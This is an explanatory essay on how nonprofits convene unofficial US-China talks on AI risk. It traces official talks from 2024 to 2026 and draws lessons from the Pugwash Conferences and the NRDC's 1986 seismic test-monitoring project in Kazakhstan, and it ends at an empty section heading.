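# Nonprofit organisations as intermediaries in US-China AI dialogue: independence, legitimacy and access

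## What track-two talks are, and where official US-China AI talks stand

Track-two diplomacy consists of unofficial talks between people from different countries on matters that their governments usually handle. The participants are mostly scholars, scientists and retired officials. They do not represent their governments, though some advise ministers. Think tanks, universities and other nonprofit organisations run most of the meetings, usually in private. Americans and Chinese have held such talks for decades, on subjects from nuclear weapons to climate change, and in recent years have added artificial intelligence (AI).

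The AI talks deal mainly with dangers that cross borders. American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Criminals or terrorists could use such systems to break into computer networks or develop biological weapons. One country could mistake a malfunctioning system in the other for a deliberate attack. Some researchers also fear loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Both governments say they want to discuss such risks, but after a first meeting in May 2024 they held no formal talks on them for two years. Nonprofit organisations continued their own talks in the meantime. What they can achieve depends on who controls them, who accepts them as hosts and whom they can reach.

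### The three tracks

Track-one talks are official talks between governments. Track-two talks are unofficial talks between people who do not represent their governments. Track-1.5 talks are also unofficial, but serving officials attend, usually in a personal capacity. For example, a diplomat who presents her government's position to Chinese officials is taking part in track-one talks. If she attends a think tank's seminar in Shanghai and speaks only for herself, the seminar is track 1.5. If she attends after retiring, and no serving officials are there, it is track two, even if she calls her old office about it afterwards.

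Governments sometimes use track-two talks to test ideas before negotiating officially. In 2022 China suspended several military dialogues with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, at the time the top China official on the National Security Council, says in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that US officials used track-two dialogues to float ideas about how military talks might resume, at what level and on what topics. They then took those ideas into official negotiations. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks at their summit in Woodside, California, in 2023.

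Passing ideas through unofficial meetings gave both sides deniability, meaning each government could say that an unofficial proposal was never its own. This was also an example of transfer, in which ideas or information from unofficial talks enter official policy. Beran's account is better evidence of transfer than most because she was describing her own government's conduct, while many claims about track two's value come from people who run the meetings. (She has since joined them as incoming president of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit that runs several such dialogues.) But these ideas started with officials, who were waiting to hear how the other side would take them, so they could enter policy more easily than an idea that starts with a professor.

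### What an outside organisation can do

The organisation that sets up a dialogue, called its convener, finds the money, invites the participants, sets the rules and runs the meetings. It normally works with a counterpart, an organisation on the other side that does the same for its own participants. Few organisations do all of these jobs well.

A host provides the venue and travel money, and sends invitations that people are willing to answer because they recognise the name. A facilitator proposes an order of topics, chairs the meeting, and keeps people talking when a session on model testing turns into a quarrel about chip exports. An organisation can host without facilitating if it lets the participants chair the meeting. Carrying messages is more delicate, because the carrier tells officials on one side what people on the other side said or might accept. The carrier needs the trust of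 both sides and has to be discreet, since people will soon stop confiding in one who publishes everything.

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who polled experts on the subject for the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, writes that both governments are still recruiting AI experts and working out their positions, while much of the technical knowledge is in companies, universities and AI safety organisations. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Singer, who convenes track-two dialogues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggests that specialists could, for example, usefully discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can find and fix the weakness. Singer adds that neither side should explain how it tries to get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge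 in fields such as biology that could increase the danger.

Finally, the participants may write a joint text, which the convener drafts or edits. Outsiders can judge the text for themselves, and nobody has to relay it. But having to agree on a text makes participants less candid. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology who took part in several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people speak more openly when they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public. A convener who wants frank talk and a signed declaration from the same two-day meeting has to plan for both, partly through the meeting's rules.

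Track-two talks cannot replace governments. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank that runs such dialogues, told NPR that the talks give each side a guide to the other's views and likely reactions. They can also give governments more time and lay groundwork. But Kennedy thinks they need some support from both governments to work at all, and cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

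### Independence, legitimacy and access

An organisation is independent to the extent that governments, funders, companies and the counterpart do not control its agenda, guest list or published results. It may be independent of its government and still depend heavily on one donor.

Legitimacy means that both governments, the participants and the public at home accept that the convener may properly do this work and does it fairly. These groups can disagree, so a convener may satisfy the scientists in the room and still look suspect to a congressional committee.

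Access involves two separate abilities, bringing influential people to the talks and getting the results to officials who can use them. A famous university, for example, may attract excellent participants but produce conclusions that no official reads.

A nonprofit that gains independence, legitimacy or access can lose one of the other two. Suppose an American nonprofit takes a State Department grant for a dialogue with Chinese AI scientists. The grant improves its access, because officials who have paid for a meeting tend to want to know what happened there, and American invitees can see that their government approves. But the Chinese scientists, and the officials who permit them to travel, now have reason to ask whether the State Department also chose the topics. The nonprofit may have complete control of its agenda but be unable to prove it. If it turns down the grant, its claim to independence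 is stronger, but American officials may not read its report.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2023 to 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to create an official dialogue on AI at the Woodside summit in November 2023. The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but issued no joint statement and announced no project. Singer attributes the failure to the two sides wanting to discuss different things. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese government sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, the rules that keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers.

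Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* supports this account but makes the contrast less sharp. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, supported by officials from the science ministry, the internet regulator and other technical agencies. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, so both delegations included diplomats. Chinese officials seem to have treated AI, like climate before it, as one part of a relationship they wanted to steady, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Both sides called the talks constructive in their separate readouts (the summaries that governments publish after a meeting), although the Americans had complained of Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese of restrictions on their industry.

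Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced afterwards that both sides wanted people, not AI, to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first statement of its kind by the two leaders, but it gave no procedure for putting the principle into practice. People disagree about whether the credit belongs to the Geneva talks, to unofficial dialogues or to neither.

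### Beijing, May 2026

The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until President Trump visited Beijing on 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs noted that the White House had made no formal announcement by then, so the American account has to come from interviews. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had discussed guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to put them up while competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

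Bessent also expected talks within four to eight weeks, though the Chinese side had not confirmed this, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter also collected Chinese specialists' proposals from that month. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and wanted narrow work on clearly shared risks, including exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured sharing incident reports and testing methods, provided the United States did not write the rules alone. Four months later the governments agreed on a channel for incidents. The timing suggests that these proposals may have influenced officials, but people in both countries had been proposing such a channel, so it does not show where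 the officials got the idea.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for trade talks. They also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's foreign ministry, the State Department and the National Security Council had led the AI talks in 2024, but trade negotiators handled this round. A convener's contacts among diplomats and security officials may therefore no longer provide access to the officials responsible for the talks.

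Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. Reports of its results conflict, partly because they were written at different times. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement", although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late that evening, and the Chinese list of results appeared the next day.

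Both official texts provide for a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ on the dialogue's name and the timing of its next exchange. The American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and places the next exchange "in November 2026". It keeps the old name even though the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new one, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, so both governments evidently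 counted some earlier meeting as part of the dialogue. The New York session is the most likely candidate, though neither text identifies it.

The Chinese list also records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This memorandum is separate from the channel for AI incidents.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, the nonprofit that Beran was to lead. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain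 Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This was not a joint commitment, and the only new agreement in the readout is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

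The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. He described the agreement in two ways, according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second version is much narrower, since it leaves out minor operations and most of what happens after a major one has begun. Without a Chinese text, there is no way to tell which version Xi accepted, if either. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

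It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, but neither the Chinese readout nor the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks mentions a session. The leaders' next chance to meet is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### How official talks break down

The incident channel is new, but Kimmel gives three precedents for how it could fail. A political crisis can end unrelated talks, as Pelosi's visit did. A channel can also go unused. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. And governments can make promises that nobody can verify. In 2015 both sides renounced cyber theft carried out "with the intent" of commercial advantage, but neither trusted the other to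 judge intent.

Kimmel's poll suggests that experience of such failures changes what people think is possible. Seven former US officials who had taken part in official US-China talks and six people involved in unofficial work on AI safety rated twelve possible topics for feasibility and value. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly everything. The poll covered only thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, so the exact numbers mean little. But the gap points to a risk for conveners, whose participants may agree on proposals that experienced negotiators would not expect to survive.

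### How many unofficial dialogues there are

The usual figures come from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), published on the day of the Geneva meeting, counted 8 track 1.5 and track two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. The count includes dialogues with Europeans as well as Americans, and treats a series of meetings as one dialogue. Only 2 of the 8 dealt mainly with the safety and governance of frontier AI. For comparison, Concordia AI put the number of unofficial US-China dialogues on all subjects at 40 or more.

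By September 2026 the figure had reached 12, according to Kimmel, who cites Concordia AI. That would be growth by half in two years, but the two figures may not count the same things. Kimmel calls the 12 "Track IIs" in a passage about AI safety, and doesn't say whether they include track 1.5 dialogues or dialogues that have ended. If all 12 are about safety, they should be compared with the earlier figure of 2, and the growth is much larger. Any such count may also be incomplete, because it includes only the dialogues its compilers know about and some conveners prefer not to advertise.

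The 2024 survey also found that most participants in the talks were foreign policy and military experts, with fewer academic scientists, people from industry, or specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity. That mix suits a convener who wants to carry messages between the two governments, but it is poor for discussing how to test AI models, which is the work Bessent described in November 2026.

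## The Pugwash Conferences and nuclear arms control

The best-known precedent for unofficial talks about AI is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957. The conferences and their main organiser, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Admirers credit the conferences with helping to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. There is good evidence that the talks changed some scientists' minds, but much less evidence that those scientists then changed their governments' policies.

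### The first meeting

In London on 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement signed by Albert Einstein and other eminent scientists. The hydrogen bomb had convinced them that war could now end the human race. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how the signatories asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists to "assemble in conference".

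Four days later Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist with interests in coal, steel and railways, offered to pay for the conference if it met at his lodge in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Russell's group turned him down, according to *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020). The group also refused the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted the scientists to meet in Monte Carlo. The organisers hoped for money without conditions and planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, but the Suez Crisis made travel difficult and they went back to Eaton. Russell and Rotblat insisted that he keep the conference separate from the retreats he already held at the lodge.

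Twenty-two scientists from ten countries attended the first Pugwash conference in July 1957. The Soviet delegation consisted of three scientists and a translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who also worked for the KGB. The American physicist Leo Szilard, in an account written that August and reprinted as *Leo Szilard*, recalled informal conversations in which a man could respond "with a frown or a smile" without having to say anything. Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to talk about nuclear policy at the time. By 1967, some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

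### The trouble with Eaton

Eaton paid for all of the first two conferences, and his office ran much of the administration. At the second, his assistant and a colleague processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and minutes, often overnight. The organisers soon looked for other funding. Austria paid for most of the third conference, in 1958, but the Americans still needed travel funds. About a dozen donors gave a total of $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton. The 1959 meeting at Baden, near Vienna, went ahead without his money or staff, and Rotblat thought it was poorly organised. The scientists met at the lodge again that August.

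According to the American organisers, Eaton never had a say in what the conferences discussed. But he was outspoken in public, and said on television in May 1958 that American domestic surveillance was more extensive than Hitler's. He visited the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Moscow that September and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. Critics accused him of breaking the Logan Act, a 1799 law that forbids private citizens to deal with foreign governments with the aim of defeating American policy. Meanwhile, he kept holding his own retreats under the Pugwash name, and few journalists distinguished them from the conferences.

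Pugwash therefore had the same problem as the imaginary nonprofit with the State Department grant. It controlled its own agenda but could not convince people that it did. The Ford Foundation declined to fund a planned conference, partly because it thought Pugwash too political and partly because it assumed that Eaton was already paying.

The break with Eaton came in September 1960, when he told reporters that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Three American members of the organising committee replied in an open letter that the Soviet scientists had offered to host because every earlier meeting had been in the West. They added that Eaton would not pay for any more conferences and would attend only as a guest. Their Soviet colleagues, who did not have to deal with a free press or an election at home, had seen less need to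 distance the conferences from Eaton. Aleksandr Topchiev, the chemist who led the Soviet group, pointed out that there would have been no meetings without Eaton, and thought a good press officer could correct any wrong impressions.

Pugwash later stopped relying on a donor who had embarrassed it and spread its fundraising among its national groups, but it was poor for years. Rotblat recalled that it "was run on a shoestring", according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. Governments also took more interest. The British Foreign Office had once regarded the conferences as communist front gatherings, but it backed the two held in Cambridge and London in 1962. Sachse notes that it also tried to influence who joined the British delegation and what they said.

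The scientists adopted the rule "private but not secret". They met behind closed doors and sent the proceedings to past participants and heads of government, but not to the press. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) describes much the same method today, with participants attending as individuals and most meetings held off the record.

### Soviet and Western participants

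Attending Pugwash as an individual meant less independence for Soviet scientists, who needed their leaders' permission to attend and sometimes came at their leaders' request. Pavlichenko was nearly always in the room, though a Soviet scientist might speak more openly to a trusted colleague on a walk.

Western scientists were freer, but some also had government ties. American delegates at times kept in close touch with the White House, partly to show foreign colleagues that they were worth talking to, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) in *Article Review Forum No. 852*. In the early 1960s, the State Department barred members of one official advisory board from pursuing separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

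The imbalance made the discussions less candid. An American could not easily tell whether a Soviet colleague was giving his own opinion or the Communist Party's, and a Soviet scientist who changed his mind had reason to hide it. Some people could not take part. Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, wrote to the conferences in 1975 and 1982, but the second letter never reached the meeting he wrote it for. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a July 2026 conference paper, treats the letters as a critique of both Soviet science diplomacy and the limits of the dialogue.

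In the early years, however, the Western scientists' lack of access was a bigger obstacle to passing ideas to governments. Khrushchev and others complained that the Americans who advised on decisions did not attend the meetings. Eugene Rabinowitch, the most active of the American organisers, agreed. He wrote to Rotblat in 1959 that a channel between governments needed the trust of the "establishments". He wanted military strategists and government advisers at the private meetings, which he said could do without campaigners such as the chemist Linus Pauling. The organisers twice postponed the Moscow conference because they could not find enough well-connected Americans willing to go, especially during a presidential campaign.

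Pugwash finally held the conference in late November 1960, just after John F. Kennedy's election. Two of the American participants, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, became advisers to the new president. Sachse judges that Wiesner's contacts with Evgenii Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at the official test-ban talks, helped keep those negotiations alive until the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Verifying a complete ban remained a problem, and an American nonprofit took up test monitoring in the 1980s.

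The Soviet scientists' closeness to their state was therefore useful on balance, at least for a convener who wanted to influence policy. It made the meetings somewhat less honest, but an independent Soviet professor whom no official trusted could have done little to promote an American idea within the government.

### How an argument about missile defence travelled

Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union were both developing them in the early 1960s. Some American scientists concluded that ABMs were dangerous, although most people thought they were harmless because they protect cities.

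Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and one builds a defence that can stop 300. Its rival can restore the old threat by building 300 more missiles, which is likely to be cheaper than the defence. The first country then needs a bigger defence, and the arms race speeds up.

Now suppose both countries have such a defence and a crisis begins. A country that attacks first might destroy 800 of its rival's missiles on the ground, and its defence could stop the remaining 200. If it waits and the rival attacks with everything, 700 missiles get through. Each side has a reason to strike first and knows that the other does too. (The numbers are invented, and real defences never worked nearly so well.)

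Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* traces the argument that missile defences encourage first strikes from the American scientists to the Soviet leadership, mostly by testing evidence that the political scientist Matthew Evangelista collected in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). The Americans worked out the argument before they took it to Pugwash, so the conferences spread it but did not produce it. Many Soviet participants would have found it strange. Their military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so its planners had little reason to worry that defences would encourage first strikes.

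In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was, by most accounts, deeply sceptical of the argument for limits. Later that year, after several informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who saw him before and after believed the meetings had changed his mind. The meetings took place outside the main conferences, but the scientists knew and trusted each other because of Pugwash. A Soviet scientist could also have read the argument in American journals, but the writers there were discussing American interests. In person, Americans could explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union and answer objections over several meetings.

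By 1967 members of the Soviet delegation were disagreeing with each other in front of foreigners. At a conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting anti-ballistic missiles and a military official from the delegation argued against it. Their disagreement caught the attention of political leaders in Moscow. In December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller dialogue that had grown out of Pugwash. Their presence made it a track-1.5 meeting.

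The next step, from Soviet scientists to Soviet leaders, is the hardest to document. Soviet Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional links to the prime minister, members of the government's arms control commission and Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev. But there is very little direct evidence that they used those links to argue against ABMs. Soviet leaders did adopt the argument in their statements and in private talks with the Americans. They may have believed it, or they may have used the Americans' own reasoning to make negotiation easier.

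In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two defensive systems, one around its capital and one around a missile launch site. They cut this to one each in 1974. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### Whether Pugwash made the difference

In international relations, an "epistemic community" is a network of experts who share an understanding of a technical problem and whose advice governments use when they are unsure what their own interests are. In 1992 the political scientist Emanuel Adler applied the idea to the ABM Treaty. He argued that American arms control experts first persuaded their own government, which made their ideas the basis for negotiation, and that the ideas also spread to Soviet experts. Pugwash served as what Adler, quoted by Kraft and Sachse, called a "switchboard" for making and keeping such connections.

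Evangelista puts more weight on the Soviet scientists. He argues that Soviet leaders had no other decisive reason to give up missile defences, so the scientists' advice mattered. He worked in the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party and the foreign ministry, which few other scholars of Pugwash had done. One of the documents he found most valuable was a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. But Millionshchikov wrote it to persuade the government to keep supporting Pugwash, so he had strong reason to overstate its achievements.

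Other accounts of the influence rest on weaker evidence than they appear to. Physics Today's *Arms control physics* credits Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich with helping to change their government's position after conversations with Americans in 1964, but its source is a footnote in a 1984 book.

The rival explanation is that official bargaining and Soviet interests would have produced the treaty anyway. American officials themselves made the case against ABMs to Soviet leaders, before and during the negotiations. Brezhnev badly wanted an arms control agreement with the United States. Soviet technical advisers may also have decided by then that the defences would not work, in which case the Soviet Union would have given up almost nothing by agreeing to ban them. Rani thinks the leaders were about as likely to have given up on the technology as to still have hopes for it,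 and the scientists' advice would have been crucial only if they still had hopes. She nevertheless counts the treaty as a "big win" for track two. A commenter on her post objected that these two judgements are hard to reconcile. The objection seems right, because an even chance that the advice mattered makes Pugwash a promising case but does not establish a win.

Influencing policy may also do little to improve it. The Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and Rani thinks the treaty did little to slow the arms race directly, though it made later negotiations easier. The historian Paul Rubinson is more critical. He argues that scientists on both sides, including those at Pugwash, helped entrench the logic of deterrence and so made a complete ban on nuclear tests impossible.

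Pugwash probably gave Soviet advisers an argument they might otherwise have heard later, or only from people they distrusted. This was a transfer of ideas, but it depended on Soviet leaders already having reasons to accept the argument.

### The Senate inquiry and the messages to Hanoi

Suspicion of the conferences persisted in Washington after the break from Eaton. In 1961 the staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee produced a 139-page analysis of Pugwash, and the Federation of American Scientists reprinted its fifteen conclusions in its newsletter that September. The staff wrote that Eaton was a Soviet sympathiser who had made the conferences possible, and that the Soviet government used them to discredit American nuclear policy. They described the Soviet delegates as disciplined representatives of their state with far more political and military experience than the Americans,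 who came as individual scientists. They also complained of secrecy, because the organisers had sent the proceedings to Khrushchev but never published them.

The staff were right that the Soviet Academy of Sciences chose the delegates and that Khrushchev got the proceedings, though under the "private but not secret" rule other heads of government got them too. But they wrongly assumed that influence ran only from the Soviet side to the American. Three years later American scientists were persuading Soviet ones to oppose a Soviet weapons programme. The subcommittee's suspicions did not stop the Kennedy administration's science advisers from attending, and their presence gave the conferences some protection. In 1964 the staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published a second analysis, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited*.

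Pugwash contacts were less successful as messengers in the Vietnam War. The conference at Sopot, Poland, discussed the war in September 1966 (Pugwash, 1966). In July 1967 Herbert Marcovitch, a French microbiologist active in Pugwash, and Raymond Aubrac, a French man who was an old friend of the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh, met Ho in Hanoi. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who attended Pugwash meetings, passed messages between the two men and the Johnson administration. In August the administration offered through them to stop bombing North Vietnam if productive talks would promptly follow. But American aircraft bombed heavily around Hanoi that month, North Vietnam refused the two men a second visit, and the exchange ended in October without agreement.

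Kubbig (1998) calls the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers" in both the Cold War and the Vietnam War, but stresses their limits. Aubrac's friendship with Ho Chi Minh gave him access that no American diplomat had, but it was of little use while the United States, whose offer he carried, was bombing North Vietnam.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

As with nuclear weapons during the Cold War, two rival powers face a technical danger from AI that many officials do not fully understand, and scientists in both countries share some of the same worries. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, openly follow the Pugwash model.

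Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than American participants, and compare them with the Soviet scientists at Pugwash. They warn that these ties may limit what Chinese participants can say, but do not consider them a reason for exclusion. The ABM case supports including such participants, since the argument most likely reached Brezhnev through the Soviet scientists' official connections. They also recommend seeking non-partisan funding, which would have spared Pugwash much of its trouble with Eaton.

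In 1957 Pugwash was almost the only place where Soviet and American scientists could discuss nuclear policy, whereas a new AI dialogue joins a dozen or so others and will probably add less. A detailed discussion of how to make an AI system safe may also reveal how to make it more capable, whereas an American could explain why missile defences were destabilising without helping anyone to build one. Guest and colleagues therefore suggest that organisers set rules against sharing technical specifics and keep discussion conceptual.

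The largest difference is ownership. The American and Soviet governments owned all the missiles and defensive systems the ABM Treaty covered, so a scientist who persuaded the leadership had persuaded the owner. Private companies own most frontier AI. A convener who convinces officials in Washington that some kind of model is too dangerous to release may still need to convince the company that built it, because the officials may lack the legal power to stop the release. New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) takes "loose inspiration" from Pugwash but proposes including business leaders and civil society groups as well as technical experts.

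Inviting AI companies makes it harder to keep the Pugwash rule that people attend as individuals. A researcher at an American AI company may know more about the risks than any official, but their employer has competitors and secrets to protect. In a dialogue with Chinese scientists, that researcher may have to be as careful about what they say as the Soviet delegates were.

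## The Natural Resources Defense Council and the monitoring of Soviet nuclear tests

In July 1986 American scientists began running seismometers in Kazakhstan, near the main Soviet nuclear test site. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), had arranged the project and raised the money. The Reagan administration was arguing that nobody could verify a ban on nuclear tests. The NRDC openly wanted a ban and hoped to show with instruments that verification was possible, whereas Pugwash had mainly given scientists a place to talk.

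### The agreement in Moscow

Young lawyers, most of them from Yale, founded the NRDC around 1970 to practise environmental law. Its physicist Thomas Cochran began working on nuclear weapons issues after Reagan took office. Cochran (2026), in *Thomas C. Cochran Oral History*, recalls trying to count secret American tests and realising that seismometers outside the Nevada Test Site could reveal them. He doubted that anyone would fund this, because monitoring only the American site would seem to favour the Soviet Union. A colleague suggested monitoring tests in both countries.

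Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, had suspended Soviet tests in the summer of 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. In January 1986 Cochran drafted identical letters asking Gorbachev and Reagan to admit citizen scientists. A Soviet diplomat in Washington insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to join the moratorium, so Cochran abandoned them and turned to scientists instead. The physicist Frank von Hippel persuaded Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who advised Gorbachev, to hold a workshop in Moscow that May. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), von Hippel recalls Velikhov describing a similar idea to him in October 1985, so it is unclear who thought of it first.

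Before leaving for Moscow, Cochran and the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, briefed the State Department. The deputy secretary replied with a short letter asking them to keep American policy in mind, which they took as permission. DeWind and Velikhov signed the agreement on 28 May.

Velikhov had acted before his government approved the project. When the Americans reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, they learned that they did not have permission to travel to the area. The Soviet military strongly opposed the project, according to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010). Cochran and Velikhov then signed a memorandum stating that the research did not need to record nuclear tests, and the team could leave for Kazakhstan. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the project on 9 July, the day the first station opened.

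Foundations, individual donors and the public paid the American costs. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put first-year costs at $2.4 million.

### The stations and the Soviet restrictions

By the end of August there were three stations, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. Pairs of American seismologists from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego and the University of Nevada worked there with Soviet colleagues, according to *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987). They started with portable surface instruments, mostly on loan from Scripps. The Soviet side then provided boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep in granite, where there is less background noise, and Scripps bought more than $600,000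 of equipment for the second phase.

The Americans could choose locations near the test site but could not enter it. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before every test to have the instruments shut down and sealed. The stations could restart after another visit the day after the test, but getting the team back to them took so long that the stations were off about half the time in the first months. Cochran argued that the shutdowns did not defeat the project's purpose, which was to show that monitors could detect secret tests. The NRDC also now received advance notice of Soviet tests, which the Soviet government had never announced before. Between Soviet tests, the stations could still record American tests in Nevada, earthquakes and industrial explosions.

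### How seismometers reveal a nuclear test

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and produces mostly compressional waves, which travel through the earth much as sound travels through air. An earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slip past each other, also produces strong shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. Seismologists can compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes, but location and depth help even more. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, over 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep or in the wrong place to be nuclear tests.

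Detecting a nuclear test was easier than catching a government that tried to hide one. Instruments in Norway had picked up a Soviet explosion of 0.25 kilotons (equivalent to 250 tons of TNT, or about 2% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield) from 3,800 kilometres away. But a government could set off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which might make the low-frequency signal 70 times weaker, and pass off what remained as a quarry blast. The cavity would weaken the high-frequency signal only about 7 to 10 times. High-frequency instruments could therefore make cheating much harder, provided that these waves travelled well through Soviet rock, which was one of the things the NRDC's stations could measure.

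The kind of treaty the United States could verify depended on how small a test monitors could identify. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that stations outside the Soviet Union were enough for tests above 10 kilotons, because nobody could secretly dig a cavity big enough to muffle them. For tests between 1 or 2 kilotons and 10, monitors would need stations inside the country and rules about large industrial explosions. Most experts thought that with both, monitors could enforce a limit of around 5 kilotons, though estimates ranged from 1 to 10. There was no convincing evidence that monitors could reliably identify a muffled test below 1 or 2 kilotons.

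### What the data showed

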